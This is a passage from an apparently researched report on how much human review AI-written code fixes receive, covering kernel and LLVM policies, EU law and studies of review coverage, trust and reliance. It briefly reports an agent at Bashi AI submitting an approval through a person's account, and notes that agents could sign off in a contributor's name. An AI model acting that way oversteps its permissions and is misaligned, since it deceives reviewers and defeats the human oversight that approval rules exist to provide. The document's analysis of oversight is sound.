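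The same document sets out a procedure for assistants that look for bugs and fix them. For any bug that isn't trivial, the assistant must try to write a small program that demonstrates it. It must then build the fix, confirm that it works, and discard it if it doesn't. It must say if it couldn't test something, because maintainers were wasting time on unverified reports and untested fixes. The assistant must never itself send anything to the project.

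The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* requires contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. Maintainers can test this understanding by asking questions, and they can reject the work of contributors who don't meet the requirement without reviewing it in detail.

Until recently, the project also asked contributors to mark AI-assisted patches with an "Assisted-by" line. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains*, only 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle carried the line, although AI use was surely much more common. Some contributors had not read the rule, and others kept quiet because they feared a backlash. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, reported that at least one maintainer was removing the lines before accepting patches. In October 2026, the project's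 senior maintainers agreed to drop the requirement, which no longer appears in the published rules.

Torvalds defended the decision on the mailing list, writing that he expects people "to understand what they are doing" whichever tools they use. Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected that a rule shows people what the project expects even if some break it.

Torvalds is right that the label was poor evidence of oversight, since contributors could add it to code they had never read or omit it from code they had studied closely. But Pinchart also has a point, because maintainers can only give generated patches the extra scrutiny the guidelines allow if they know which patches are generated. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* notes that the proposal to drop the label left the guidelines unchanged. They still ask contributors to describe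 the tools they used, and honest contributors will presumably keep doing so. The rule that only people may sign off also depends on honesty, since an agent with access to a contributor's email could type the contributor's name.

LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, adopted a similar policy in early 2026. Contributors may use AI tools, but they must read and review the output before asking anyone else to, and be able to answer questions about it. The policy also bars agents from acting in the project's spaces without a person's approval.

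Other projects refuse generated code. NetBSD, another operating system, has barred it since 2024, and the company System76 bars it from its COSMIC desktop, according to *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026). NetBSD is mainly concerned about licensing. It presumes that generated code is tainted, and its guidelines bar developers from adding it without written permission from the core team. A ban saves maintainers from reviewing such code only if contributors admit to using AI, and the kernel's experience suggests that many would not.

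Most projects that have a policy fall somewhere between these positions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required disclosure and 74% required human involvement.

Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. The respondents were willing to review an AI-written pull request if it had a limited scope, a rationale that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automated checks, and a contributor who would answer questions. They also wanted to know who would maintain the code after it was merged. The survey shows what reviewers say they want, and the same people may be less strict when many pull requests are waiting. An approval or sign-off does not establish who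 will maintain the code. If a fix fails six months later, the project needs someone who can repair it, and the person who approved it may know very little about it.

### Company rules and the law

Companies can go further than open-source projects because they can tell named employees to review particular changes. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon, after a series of outages, would have senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon disputed that AI-written code had caused the outages. Such a rule applies directly to coding tools and gives the decision to someone more likely to understand the system. But a senior engineer who has to approve fifty extra changes a week on top of her own work would have less time to review each one.

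A company that requires human approval must also make sure that a person gives it. Manji recommends that agents have their own accounts, that only people control the protection settings, and that teams record who made each decision through a channel that no agent can use. Separate accounts are not enough, because a GitHub account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews, and since September 2026 GitHub's own AI reviewer has been able to give approvals that count towards the required number. The approval rule must therefore count only approvals from a list of named people. Manji also advises teams to state what an approval means, for example that the reviewer checked the agents' findings and accepted the change. Bashi AI had not yet put these proposals into practice when Manji wrote.

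European law regulates some AI systems and most commercial software, but it has few rules on who must read a fix. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to Sterz and colleagues, who analysed a near-final text. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking.

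These duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants, mark students' work or assess individuals' creditworthiness. The Act's high-risk list does not include writing code, so a coding agent does not fall under Article 14 merely because it repairs software. Suppose the lender used an AI system to score individual borrowers. Once the high-risk duties apply, the system's provider would have to make it possible for a person to override a borrower's score. Article 14 would not require anyone to read a generated patch to the scoring code, although a bad patch could affect every borrower at once. Other parts of the Act, such as its rules on quality management, may require the provider to control such changes, but they don't require a person to review each one.

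The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant to security fixes. It covers products with digital elements, which means most hardware and software sold in the EU. While a manufacturer supports a product, it must deal with vulnerabilities without delay, provide security updates, and regularly test and review the product's security. It must also warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in the product. The reporting duties are due to start in September 2026 and most of the others in December 2027.

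The manufacturer has the same duty to fix a vulnerability whether a person or an agent writes the patch, and can't pass that duty to the engineer who approved the patch or the company that supplied the agent. A coding tool sold as software can itself be a product under the Act, and its maker then has to fix vulnerabilities in the tool. That does not make the maker responsible for every patch the tool writes for customers. Volunteers who publish open-source code outside any commercial activity are largely exempt.

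The Act does not require a person to review each fix, and its requirement to act quickly may discourage careful review. A manufacturer that knows attackers are using a flaw has good reason to release a plausible patch immediately and review it closely later. That may be the right choice, but the manufacturer should then record that the review is pending.

### The objection about blame

Naming a reviewer may do little except give the company a person to blame. If an agent produces a hundred fixes a day and the company makes one engineer responsible for approving them, she can't examine them all properly. When a bad one gets through, her name is on the approval, while the people who bought the agent and set the pace can say that they followed the process. The vendor can also say that the customer decided to merge the fix. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge the broader worry that human oversight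 may serve mainly to legitimise flawed systems.

On their account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. An engineer with three minutes per fix lacks epistemic access to most of what she approves, so putting her name on the approval does not make her responsible for the bug. Several people can share responsibility, and the manager who set the pace may meet all three conditions. The company can fairly name a reviewer if it also gives her the time, information and authority to do the job.

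There is some evidence that overseers see it this way. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants supervised a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. The results concern how people perceived their role in a simulated task, so they cannot establish who was to blame. They do suggest that a reviewer whose veto is only nominal will not feel very responsible for the outcome. If so, naming her is unlikely to make her more careful.

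The reply is a moral one. Sterz and colleagues warn that their account of responsibility is not a blueprint for the law, and an employer could accept all of it and still discipline the engineer. To protect her, the limits of the review have to be recorded beforehand: how many fixes she had to handle, how long she had, and what she did not check.

Naming a reviewer can improve the review. People who expect to justify their decisions may pay closer attention, according to Sterz and colleagues. But they note that someone who has to file a report whenever she overrides a system may let a bad output stand to avoid writing one. Code review often has a similar imbalance, because reviewers have to explain a rejection but not an approval.

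A team could correct this by also asking the reviewer to write a sentence with each approval stating what she checked. For fix B, she might write that she confirmed with the credit team that new borrowers get the standard rate. An investigator would learn far more from that sentence than from her name, but only if she wrote it herself, because an agent with access to her account could write it too.

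## How much human review AI-written changes receive

Reviewers seldom leave a detailed record of their review, so researchers who study how much review AI-written changes get have to count what appears on the pull request, such as comments, requests for alterations and approvals. It helps to distinguish coverage, depth and capacity when reading their results. Coverage is the share of changes that receive any review. Depth is how much a review examines, which might be only the changed lines, or also the code that depends on them and the running program. A team whose reviewers glance at every diff and approve it has complete coverage but almost no depth. Capacity is how much review a team can supply in a given time.

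### Coverage

Much of the evidence comes from AIDev, a public dataset of more than 932,000 GitHub pull requests. Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 that five coding agents wrote between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, in projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's rough measure of popularity). *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) determines who reviewed each of these pull requests and compares agents' pull requests with people's in repositories that had both.

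| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | Reviewed only by AI agents | At least one human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, all repositories | 33,596 | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| By agents, shared repositories | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| By people, shared repositories | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

The 61.4% figure may reflect a few unusual projects more than common practice. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 of the 2,807 repositories in this subset supplied half of the pull requests, and one supplied 8,913. In the shared repositories, agents' pull requests were slightly more likely than people's to have a recorded review, and a person took part in about 30% of the pull requests from each group.

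However, people were the only reviewers on 16.5% of pull requests written by people, compared with 5.7% of those written by agents. Of the comments people left on agents' pull requests, 26% were instructions to an AI agent, such as "@coderabbit fix lint failure", compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. A reviewer might write such an instruction after reading the code closely or after only noticing that a check had failed. Duma and colleagues put nearly all the other comments in a single category because they could not reliably separate criticism of the code from remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). The 30% can therefore include pull requests on which the only human comment was "thanks".

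Two studies with data from 2026 report much higher coverage, partly because they also count approvals. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined open-source repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. About 80% of merged pull requests with no detectable AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author, the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with detectable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Review fell sharply among 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% in the recent data. The recent figure is about 40% when the comparison includes only repositories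 that stayed active.

The other study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that time, the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. But among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those the company had labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review.

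There is little sign that reviewers in the same project or company skip a change because AI wrote it. Reviewers cover a smaller share of changes when an account or company produces more than people can look at, and human-written changes then go unreviewed too.

### What a missing comment can show

Duma and colleagues classed every pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they couldn't distinguish silent approval from neglect in their data. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests were approved without a written comment, both before and after AI use became common. Duma and colleagues' rule would count most of these as unreviewed.

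A developer may also read the code before the pull request exists. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, notes that many agents' pull requests come from the account of a developer who often works in the repository. That developer might have studied the diff in an editor, run the program and discarded earlier attempts, and GitHub would show none of this. Such checks are valuable, but they don't provide the second reviewer that a two-person rule is meant to guarantee.

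The speed at which pull requests close is ambiguous for the same reason. Siddiq and colleagues found that half of the agents' non-security pull requests closed within about seven minutes of opening. For OpenAI's Codex, the median was about one minute. Nobody can examine a substantial diff in a minute, so either someone had read those changes before the pull request was opened or nobody read them before the merge.

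The counts can also overstate human review. If an agent submits an approval through a person's account, as happened at Bashi AI, a researcher working from GitHub's records would normally count that as human review.

### Depth

Another approach is to check whether review led to changes. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected by hand 717 pull requests by agents in AIDev projects with at least 500 stars. Of the 364 that were merged, 79.1% showed no feedback that led to a revision and no edits by a reviewer. In 7.7%, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 7.7% a reviewer edited the code directly. The record was unclear for the rest. When people stepped in, they commonly dealt with missing tests, the setup of automated checks or the project's conventions, and less often with what the code did.

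A merge without revision is weak evidence of a shallow review, because good code needs no revision. Human-written code is often merged unchanged too. Watanabe and colleagues, cited by Siddiq and colleagues, compared pull requests made with Claude Code to human ones in 157 projects. The share merged without revision was 54.9% for Claude Code and 58.5% for people.

A project's rejection rate is also a poor measure of how often its reviewers find faults. Of the 353 rejected pull requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, 35.7% had a visible technical failure, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work or being inactive for a long time. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

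Only a minority of changes receive written comments, but these give a better idea of what reviewers looked at. According to Farrag's summary, Haider and Zimmermann sorted the comments on agents' pull requests in AIDev by theme and found that the most common was whether the code worked correctly. Farrag measured whether reviewers looked beyond the diff by checking how many of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests named an existing part of the repository outside the change. In one comment, a reviewer pointed out that an agent's documentation should recommend a different function, defined in a file the agent had not touched.

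Only 6.5% of the comments did this, although Farrag's method misses many such references, so the true share is probably higher. These comments matter for fixes because a fix can cause harm in code outside the diff. Fix A, for instance, causes harm in `choose_rate`, so a reviewer who comments only on the changed lines would have nothing to object to.

Studies disagree on whether AI-written code takes more rounds of review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations had 11.8% more rounds when people reviewed AI-written code than when they reviewed human-written code, which averaged 1.76 rounds. The difference is about a fifth of a round, and some of it comes from agents replying to comments, which prolongs a conversation whether or not the reviewer looks at the code again. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number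 of review rounds, but AI-labelled pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. These comparisons accounted for the size of the change. Neither study suggests that people review AI-written code less thoroughly than human-written code once they start.

In the AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate for pull requests with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the others. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor came to submit almost three times as much code. If much of the extra code consists of long, repetitive tests, it may need fewer comments per line, which could explain part of the fall. The researchers also use the decline to argue for their own auditing scheme. Still, if reviewers write the same number of comments on three times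 as much code, they are probably examining each line less closely.

### Capacity

Suppose a team has 12 reviewer-hours a day and a careful review takes 30 minutes, so it can review 24 changes a day. Its developers start using agents, and 40 changes arrive each day. If reviewers keep spending 30 minutes on each change, 16 are left over every day, and 80 are waiting by the end of a five-day week. If they clear the queue daily, the average review falls to 18 minutes, which can happen without anyone deciding to shorten reviews.

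At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company had also grown, so it had 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

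At those ratios, the team in the example would have 18 hours a day to review about 74 changes, or less than 15 minutes each. The changes would also be longer, since the median pull request at the company grew from 35 lines to 61.

As the number of pull requests grew, the median reviewer there continued to give about three reviews with comments each month, while the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled. As a result, the share of pull requests that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%, and the company began to approve some changes automatically. If humans still reviewed 89% of pull requests in early 2025, about nine times as many were going without human review by April 2026, because there were far more pull requests and a larger share of them received no human review.

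He and colleagues found little evidence of damage. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the researchers could not observe defects, outages or code that had become harder to maintain, and they studied only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that in open-source projects, agents' merged changes were more likely than people's to need a later fix. Earlier research by McIntosh and colleagues, cited by Farrag, also linked low review coverage of human-written code to more defects after release.

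Limited human capacity may also explain why much more code has not led to much more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. Releases rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total app use did not.

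Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means AI can replace human effort only to a small extent. At an elasticity of zero, extra AI work would add nothing without more human work. Review is one likely bottleneck, but people also decide what to build, test the software and persuade others to use it. The figures do not separate these tasks.

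Open-source projects can't simply assign more staff to review. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the extra work reviewers must do when a generated change lacks what their respondents asked for. They cite Afroz and colleagues, who studied 294 repositories and estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Maintainers short of time may be turning away contributors they don't know, including some who understand their changes well.

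### Sorting changes by risk

A team that can't review every change carefully can give more time to the risky ones. In the example, suppose that 20 of the 40 daily changes are routine, such as spelling corrections in documentation, and need only six minutes each, or two hours in total. The remaining ten hours are enough to give each of the other 20 changes its full 30 minutes. The team keeps up without rushing the risky changes, provided that it has sorted the changes correctly.

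He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests can go through without human approval, and track the code that people no longer review. This is better than leaving the decision to tired reviewers at the end of the day. Teams still need a way to choose those pull requests, and the obvious criteria have weaknesses.

Reviewers already seem to informally give security-related changes more scrutiny. Siddiq and colleagues identified 1,293 security-related pull requests from AI agents. These received an average of 2.5 comments, compared with 1.0 for other pull requests, and took a median of almost four hours to close, compared with seven minutes for the others. Maintainers merged 61.5% of the security-related pull requests and 77.3% of the others.

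Most of the gap in merge rates between security changes and others came from size, which the researchers judged by description length. When the description was under 70 words, maintainers merged security changes as often as others, and both kinds closed within minutes. Description length is a crude measure of size, but the result suggests that briefly described security fixes get no special attention. A vulnerability can depend on a single line, so approving these fixes without careful review is dangerous.

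Software could sort the pull requests instead. Siddiq and colleagues trained several models to predict which security-related pull requests maintainers would reject, using only information available when the pull request opened. The most accurate model was right 71% of the time, compared with about 62% for always guessing "merged". Another model caught 85% of the rejected pull requests, but maintainers had merged almost half of the pull requests it flagged.

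Even a perfect predictor of rejection would be a poor guide to risk. Many rejected pull requests are merely duplicates or abandoned work, and reviewers merge some changes that are wrong. A sorter needs to pick out the changes that will cause trouble, and these hardly stood out at the time of merging in *Who Finishes the Job?*

Most of these methods would miss Fix A. It is short, and its description might mention only the crash, so a rule based on size or wording would put it in the six-minute pile. A rule based on consequences could catch it only if someone had already recorded that `late_share` affects interest rates. The agent that wrote the fix may also have written the description, so a sorter that uses the description depends on the agent's own understanding of the change.

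Having an AI review the routine changes would save more time, but it may focus on different issues than a human reviewer would. In *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), security accounted for 19.1% of human reviews and 2.0% of AI reviews.

A team can find out what its sorting misses by fully reviewing a random sample of its routine changes. In the example, reviewing two a day this way would take an extra 48 minutes, or a little over two minutes from the review of each of the 20 risky changes. Over 20 working days, the team would check 40 of its 400 routine changes. If two of the 40 were wrong, it could estimate that about 20 of the 400 were, though with so small a sample the true number could easily be half or double that. This estimate covers only the mistakes that a 30-minute review can find.

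In the audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI laboratories, auditors could also select work at random, as well as choosing work that seems important or risky. The people responsible for the work would have to explain its design and behavior to an independent auditor without help from AI. If they couldn't, the laboratory would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could. Such an audit takes far longer than counting comments, but it directly tests whether anyone understood the work.

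## Trust in a fix and reliance on it

A reviewer with 15 minutes for a change can't check all of it, so she has to take part of it on trust. Trust is an attitude of expecting the fix to be right and accepting the risk that it isn't. She relies on the fix when she acts on it, by merging it or building on it, without confirming for herself that it is right.

Trust and reliance can change independently. A developer whose coding agent has been right for months may come to trust it, but if her company makes her run every fix against real data, she will go on checking as before. An hour before a release, she might rely on the agent more without trusting it more, merging a fix she doubts because nobody has time to write another.

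An approval doesn't prove reliance either. Suppose two reviewers approve fix B, the correct fix for the lender's crash. The first asked the credit team how to treat new borrowers and ran the program with an empty list of payments. The second only saw that the tests passed. Both made the right decision, but only the second relied on the agent. A count of accepted fixes therefore measures reliance only roughly, though a survey can measure trust.

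### Two kinds of error

Reliance is appropriate when a reviewer accepts correct fixes and rejects wrong ones. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong fixes that the reviewer accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct fixes that the reviewer rejects.

Suppose an agent submits 100 fixes, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. Ravi accepts all 100. Lena examines each one and accepts 64 of the correct fixes and 5 of the wrong ones.

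| | Ravi | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fixes accepted, of 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Wrong fixes accepted, of 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 80 | 79 |
| False acceptance rate | 100% | 25% |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 20% |
| Merged fixes that are correct | 80% | 93% |

Ravi has the better accuracy score, although he did no reviewing. Lena merges 15 fewer wrong fixes than he does and rejects 16 more correct ones. Her decisions are better if merging a wrong fix does over about 7% more harm than rejecting a correct one. In most projects it does far more harm, because rejecting a correct fix usually leads to some extra discussion or rework. The exception is an urgent security fix, where rejecting a correct fix leaves the vulnerability open to attackers.

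Lena wouldn't necessarily become a better judge by becoming more suspicious. If she refused everything that looked odd, she would stop more wrong fixes but also more correct ones. To accept fewer wrong fixes and also reject fewer correct ones, she needs better evidence, more time or more skill. For the same reason, a study that finds people accepting fewer machine-written fixes has not shown that they rely on machines more appropriately.

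A better agent also makes Lena's job less rewarding. Suppose 95 of the 100 fixes are now correct and her two rates stay the same. She stops about four wrong fixes and lets one through, but she refuses 19 correct ones. Only about one in six of her objections is justified, compared with about half before. She might reasonably decide to check less, and the few wrong fixes would then be more likely to get past her.

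### What programmers say they trust

Developers most often say that more tests would make them trust a generated fix. Noller, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair*, surveyed software practitioners and analysed 103 responses. They found that 72% of respondents were willing to review generated patches. The same share would look at up to five patches for a bug before losing trust or interest, but only 22% would look at as many as ten. Most respondents (93%) said additional test cases would raise their trust, and 70% said the same of logical constraints, which are formal statements of what the program must do. About three-quarters said it would help to know how much of the code the tests had run.

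Tests can also produce misplaced trust. In the same study, Noller and colleagues gave five repair tools an hour each on 60 real bugs. One of the tools, Fix2Fit, generates extra tests to weed out patches that make the program crash. When it had to find the fault itself, it produced surviving patches for 14 bugs, but only two of those bugs had a correct patch among the first ten. These tools predate the use of language models for repair, and today's agents do much better. Still, Fix2Fit's results show that a tool can supply what developers ask for and be wrong most of the time.

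The survey asked people what they would trust. In *Would You Fix This Code for Me?*, Alarcon, Walter and colleagues (2020) came closer to measuring behavior by asking 51 programmers whether they would use particular repairs. Some participants read that the repairs came from GenProg, an early search tool, and others that they came from "Bill", an experienced programmer at a government contractor. Each participant examined five repairs, one of which the researchers later dropped from the analysis. Participants said they would use about 76% of the repairs attributed to Bill and 41% of those attributed to GenProg. They rated Bill's repairs 5.0 out of 7 for trustworthiness and GenProg's 4.0.

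The two groups saw different code, so this apparent prejudice against machines may have had more to do with the code than with its author. People wrote the repairs attributed to Bill, while GenProg generated its own and often writes code that no person would. An earlier experiment by Ryan and colleagues, which Alarcon and colleagues describe, gives some support to this explanation. Everyone in it saw GenProg's repairs, but some participants believed that a person had written them. After reading the code, those participants trusted the supposed person less than before, apparently because they had expected better of a human, while trust in GenProg held steady.

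Alarcon and colleagues considered all the repairs reliable, which would mean that participants wrongly rejected more than half of GenProg's repairs. But experts had judged some of the repairs only plausible, and a programmer may reject strange code that works because someone will have to maintain it.

### What a label does to the reader

Researchers can separate the effect of the label from that of the code by showing people the same code with and without the label. Some also track reviewers' eye movements, since people are poor judges of how carefully they read.

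*Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram and colleagues, 2020), an eye-tracking study, predates the widespread use of AI coding assistants. According to *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), it found that reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had produced the patch. This could help or harm the review, since a reviewer may study the tests to find out what they miss or may take passing tests as proof that the patch is correct.

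Khojah and colleagues ran an experiment with 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Each person reviewed four short Python files. In two of the files, a header marked one or two passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them, although people had written all the code. The researchers rotated the labels so that each passage was labelled for some participants and not for others.

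Khojah and colleagues measured fixations, in which the eye rests on one spot for more than a fifth of a second, and saccades, the jumps between fixations. Total fixation time shows how long someone looked at a passage. They used saccade length to measure thoroughness, because people who read closely tend to make shorter jumps.

Participants looked longer at code passages with the AI label. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a 25-line passage and about five seconds, or a third, on a six-line passage with nested conditions. It made no clear difference on very short passages. Participants' eye jumps were about the same length with or without the label, so by this measure they read the labeled code no more thoroughly.

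The extra time was not necessarily wasted. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not score whether participants found them. They cite a study by Chandrika and colleagues in which reviewers who looked longer at faulty code also found more bugs, although people may keep looking at a bug because they have already noticed it. Some of the extra time may also have gone into comparing the code with the prompt, which 14 of the 32 participants said they used in their review. Reviewers can make that comparison carefully even if their eyes don't make shorter jumps.

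In the interviews, trust and behavior were only loosely connected. Twenty participants said the label had not changed how they reviewed, although some still gave the labelled passages an extra glance. One test manager trusted AI-written code more than human code, yet spent more time on the files that contained it. The other 12 said they looked for different things. Those who trusted AI expected its logic to be sound and checked style and consistency, while those who distrusted it concentrated on the logic. Reviewers who checked style would be more likely to miss the error in Fix A, which gives new borrowers the best rate.

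Other labels can have similar effects. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students each reviewed six patches to a Java charting program. The researchers varied each patch's stated priority (high or low) and its author's stated seniority (senior or junior developer). Students spent an average of 449 seconds on high-priority patches and 406 on low-priority ones, and rated the high-priority ones better in overall quality. They accepted 56% of the high-priority patches and 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The author's stated seniority changed where students looked but had no clear effect on their ratings or decisions.

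Unlike Khojah and colleagues, Yabesi and colleagues scored the decisions as right or wrong. Students were right about 70% of the high-priority patches and 63% of the low-priority ones, and the difference was again not significant. But a single accuracy figure can't distinguish a reviewer like Ravi from one like Lena. If urgency had made the students accept more correct patches and more wrong ones, the two effects could have largely cancelled out in that figure.

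### Working from a suggested fix

Experiments on reliance usually give developers a bug and a suggested patch, then examine what they submit. Excluding experiments that vary the explanation, four are directly relevant to generated fixes. Two, from 2014 and 2019, predate AI coding assistants. The other two appeared in 2024 but also tested older repair tools, so none of the four shows how developers handle fixes from today's agents.

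For the 2014 experiment in *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, Tao, Kim and colleagues recruited 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers and 23 people from an online job marketplace. Participants worked on up to five real bugs. For each bug, a participant got either the name of the faulty method, a low-quality patch or a high-quality patch. Both kinds of patch passed the tests. The quality labels came from an earlier survey in which 85 developers and students ranked the patches by acceptability.

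Participants submitted correct fixes 48% of the time when they knew only the bug's location, 71% with a high-quality patch, and 33% with a low-quality patch. The gain was statistically significant, but the drop was not quite significant (p = 0.09). How much a high-quality patch helped depended heavily on the bug. On the hardest bug, 70% of the fixes from people with the high-quality patch were correct, while nobody in the other groups fixed it correctly. On the easiest, people who knew only the location did best.

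Tao and colleagues used the better-ranked of two patches for each bug as the "high-quality" one, so these patches were not necessarily correct. One participant complained that a high-quality patch was incomplete. It checked two values that could be missing, but the program had already used one of them a line or two earlier. Tao's results therefore show that better suggestions lead to better fixes, but don't give a false acceptance rate.

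In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) gave six doctoral students five patches for each of two bugs. For each bug, all five patches passed the tests, but only one was correct. Another six students got only the faulty line. The students with patches produced about as many correct fixes as the others and were no faster. Of the 12 fixes submitted by the students with patches, seven were suggested patches applied unchanged, and most of the students who used a patch picked a wrong one.

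Part of the trouble was that the students preferred small edits. On average, they spent only about 3% of their time on patches that made larger changes, such as removing a whole branch of the code, which was the correct fix for one of the bugs. The study had too few participants to establish a rate, but it shows that including the correct patch in a list is of little use to someone who can't recognise it.

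*Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024) provides the clearest measurement. Forty students, with a median of six years' programming experience, each tried to fix four of nine real bugs in Java projects, with about half an hour for each. Each student had no suggestion for one bug, a wrong patch from a repair tool for another, a correct patch from a tool for a third, and the project developers' own patch for the fourth. All the patches passed the project's tests. The researchers warned the students that passing the tests did not prove a bug was fixed, and did not tell them where a patch came from or whether it was correct.

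| Suggestion | Correct fix | Wrong fix that passed the tests | Fix that failed a test | No fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Wrong, from a tool | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct, from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, from the developers | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

(The last two rows add up to more than 80 because the tool's patch for one bug was identical to the developers', so nine attempts count in both.)

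Eladawy and colleagues found that a correct suggestion from a tool raised the share of attempts that succeeded from 38% to 98%. They report this as a 14,000% increase in success, but that figure is a ratio of odds from a statistical model. A wrong suggestion lowered the share to 20%, though this fall could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The number of wrong fixes that passed the tests rose from 6 to 27, an increase much too large to be due to chance.

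The wrong suggestions mostly turned visible failures into hidden ones. Without help, 19 of the 40 attempts ended with no fix or with one that failed a test, so a team would have known the bug was still there. With a wrong suggestion, only 5 attempts ended that way. The other wrong fixes would have passed the project's automated checks and looked finished when they reached a reviewer.

These counts also give a rough estimate of how accurate a tool must be for its suggestions to help. If more than about 23% of its suggestions are correct, developers end up with more correct fixes than they would without it. But they also end up with more wrong fixes that pass the tests, unless at least 78% of the suggestions are correct. In the SWE-ABS study, about 80% of the agents' passing patches also passed stronger tests, which would put them just above the higher figure. The comparison is loose, since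 the students were working on other bugs in unfamiliar code, but it suggests that a tool can be right most of the time and still add hidden faults.

The students noticed problems with the wrong suggestions, rating their quality 6.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.8 for the tools' correct ones. One wrote that a patch seemed to be "treating symptoms rather than disease". Yet two-thirds of the attempts that started from a wrong suggestion ended in a wrong fix that passed the tests, so lower trust did not reliably reduce reliance.

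The experiment's setup may have encouraged this. The students had limited time, didn't know the projects and couldn't ask a colleague, so submitting a doubtful patch may have seemed better than submitting nothing. A reviewer at work can usually send a fix back. Experience did not measurably help, but all the participants were students, so the result is weak evidence about a maintainer who has worked on the same code for ten years.

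Students could not explain the defect in 30 of 40 cases after working from a wrong suggestion, compared with 27 of 89 after a correct one. When they didn't understand the defect, they still submitted the suggestion about three-quarters of the time, whether it was right or wrong. A reviewer who asks the developer what caused the bug might therefore catch some wrong fixes that the tests would miss.

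Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024), in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, studied the reviewer's decision more directly by asking 72 master's students to adopt or reject patches that repair tools had proposed for real vulnerabilities. The students found it easier to recognise wrong patches than correct ones, so their false acceptance rate was lower than their false rejection rate. They also distinguished correct patches from partly correct ones, which the researchers had not expected.

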